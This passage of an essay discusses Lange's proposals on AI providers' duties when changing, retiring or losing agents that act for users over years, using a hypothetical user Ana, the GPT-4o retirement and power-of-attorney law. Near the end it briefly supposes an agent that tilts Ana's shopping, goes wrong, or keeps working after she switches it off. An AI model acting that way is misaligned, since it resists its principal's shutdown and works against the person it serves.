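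Lange's clearest evidence of harm after a change comes from research on Replika, an AI companion app. Active users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to their closest human friend. After an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in the Replika user community rose about fivefold. This shows distress among people who post about a companion, but it is weaker evidence about users of a bookkeeping agent. Lange thinks people who have built their work around an assistant also lose something when it changes, even if they don't feel attached to it.

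Besides honest commitments at the start, he asks companies to do four things when they make a material change:

- announce it before it takes effect;
- explain the reasons in terms that help users decide whether to stay;
- preserve users' history, in portable form where the company's systems permit;
- let users leave, with a reasonable transition period.

Advance notice can give users time to prepare for a model's retirement, but those who want that particular model still lose it, as happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models users could choose. Many objected, some because they felt they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and many of the model's remaining users protested again.

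Two weeks may be enough to get used to a different chatbot, but it would be short for Ana, who would have to find another agent, check how it handles her bank and her clinic, and move ten years of records. Someone who used an agent once to book a hotel might not notice that the company had withdrawn it.

A company can give plenty of notice and still breach what Lange calls the duty of good faith. In his example, a developer decides that users would be better off if its assistant challenged them more often. It announces and explains the change, even though it expects to lose business. The update overrides the settings of some users who had set up the assistant to work differently. Lange objects that these users never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant, even if it is right about what is good for them. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently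 but lets her own ideology determine the investments.

He accepts changes needed to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect minors and other people, if that is the company's real reason for making them. He wants a stronger justification for changes based mainly on the company's view of users' welfare and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose. He also recommends that companies review material changes internally, involve established users in decisions where feasible, and record their reasons.

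This would help Ana if an update made her agent refuse risky investments that she had expressly allowed. But Lange also writes that developers have no authority to impose new designs on users who enrolled in earlier ones. Taken literally, this might require a provider to run a 2026 model until 2036 for anyone who preferred it. Lange accepts that the duties he describes don't forbid every change, but he doesn't say whether cost or low demand would justify retiring a model. A provider could more realistically promise to keep Ana's settings and the limits on her agent's authority when it replaces the model, and to tell her which of the agent's habits are likely to change.

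Insolvency is worse because soon nobody may be left to keep any promise. Under section 3.07 of the Restatement, an agent that isn't an individual normally loses its authority when it stops existing or begins a process that will end its existence. If Ana had appointed a company as her agent, its authority could end while its servers were still running and her software was still paying bills.

Lawyers who practise alone have had to plan for something similar. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, they may need to name another competent lawyer who, if they died or became disabled, would review their files, notify each client, and decide whether anything needed immediate attention. Without a plan, a court may be able to appoint a lawyer to do this. A provider of standing representatives could likewise name another company and set aside enough money to keep essential payments going for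 two or three months. Ana should be able to approve that company in advance, since it would receive her medical letters and bank statements.

### Handing over ten years of work

The hotel agent's appointment ends completely when a single credential expires. To dismiss the ten-year agent completely, Ana has to cut off its access to every service it uses. If it has access to 60 accounts, and each attempt to cut it off has an independent 99% chance of success, there is a 45% chance that at least one account stays open. She needs a list of all the accounts, a confirmation from each service, and a copy of the list outside the agent's control in case the agent itself has gone wrong. She should also tell the people it dealt with, such as the landlord and the plumber, who may otherwise keep accepting its instructions.

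To take over, a successor needs Ana's passwords and has to know that her prescription is due on Thursday, that the landlord is waiting for an answer, and why she chose the more expensive insurance last year. Its predecessor's opinions of her are less useful. If the old agent wrongly concluded in year three that she is careless with money, the new one will repeat the mistake unless Ana finds and removes that entry before the transfer.

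The Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets a principal name successors in advance. A successor normally gets the same authority as the first agent, but the commentary advises people to consider whether that is wise. For instance, a wife might be suited to making gifts from her husband's money, but the child who succeeds her might not be. Ana could at first allow a new AI agent only to prepare payments, then let it make them after a few months of good work.

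The commentary also warns against giving two agents full authority at once, because they may act inconsistently and the principal has to monitor both. During a handover, the old agent could keep permission to read Ana's accounts and answer questions while only the new one acts. The act requires a successor who actually knows of a predecessor's breach of duty to tell the principal, or to protect her interests if she is incapacitated. A new agent that compared old receipts with market prices might find the 2% tilt in Ana's shopping that she never noticed.

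Ana should get her records back before the provider deletes them, because if the files disappear on the day she leaves, neither she nor a successor can check what the agent did. The act gives an agent 30 days to answer a proper request for records, and another 30 if he explains why he needs more time. After the principal's death, her personal representative can make the request. An AI provider could follow a similar timetable, then delete its own copies once Ana or her representative had confirmed that the records were complete. If the provider had trained a model on her letters, deleting the files wouldn't remove what the model had learned from them.

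### Review dates

Agency law never requires Ana to reconsider a long appointment. Under the uniform act, a power of attorney doesn't expire just because time has passed, so one she signed at forty-five can still be valid when she is eighty. The rule protects people who made plans many years before they fell ill. It also lets an agent keep broad authority for decades because nobody has thought about it.

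A power of attorney can set its own end date, so Ana could choose one or give her AI agent authority for one year at a time. But automatic expiry is dangerous if she has lost capacity by then, because she couldn't renew the appointment and her bills would go unpaid. In that case, the decision whether to renew should pass to her sister or someone else she has named, while the agent continues with essential payments.

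A yearly review could cover which accounts the agent can use, which schedules still have a purpose, and whether its profile of Ana is still accurate. A change of model, a marriage, a serious illness or the sale of the provider should prompt another review. Ana could also switch the agent off for a weekend each year and pay a few bills herself. If she couldn't find the bank's website, or the agent kept working after she switched it off, she would find out while she still had time to fix the problem.
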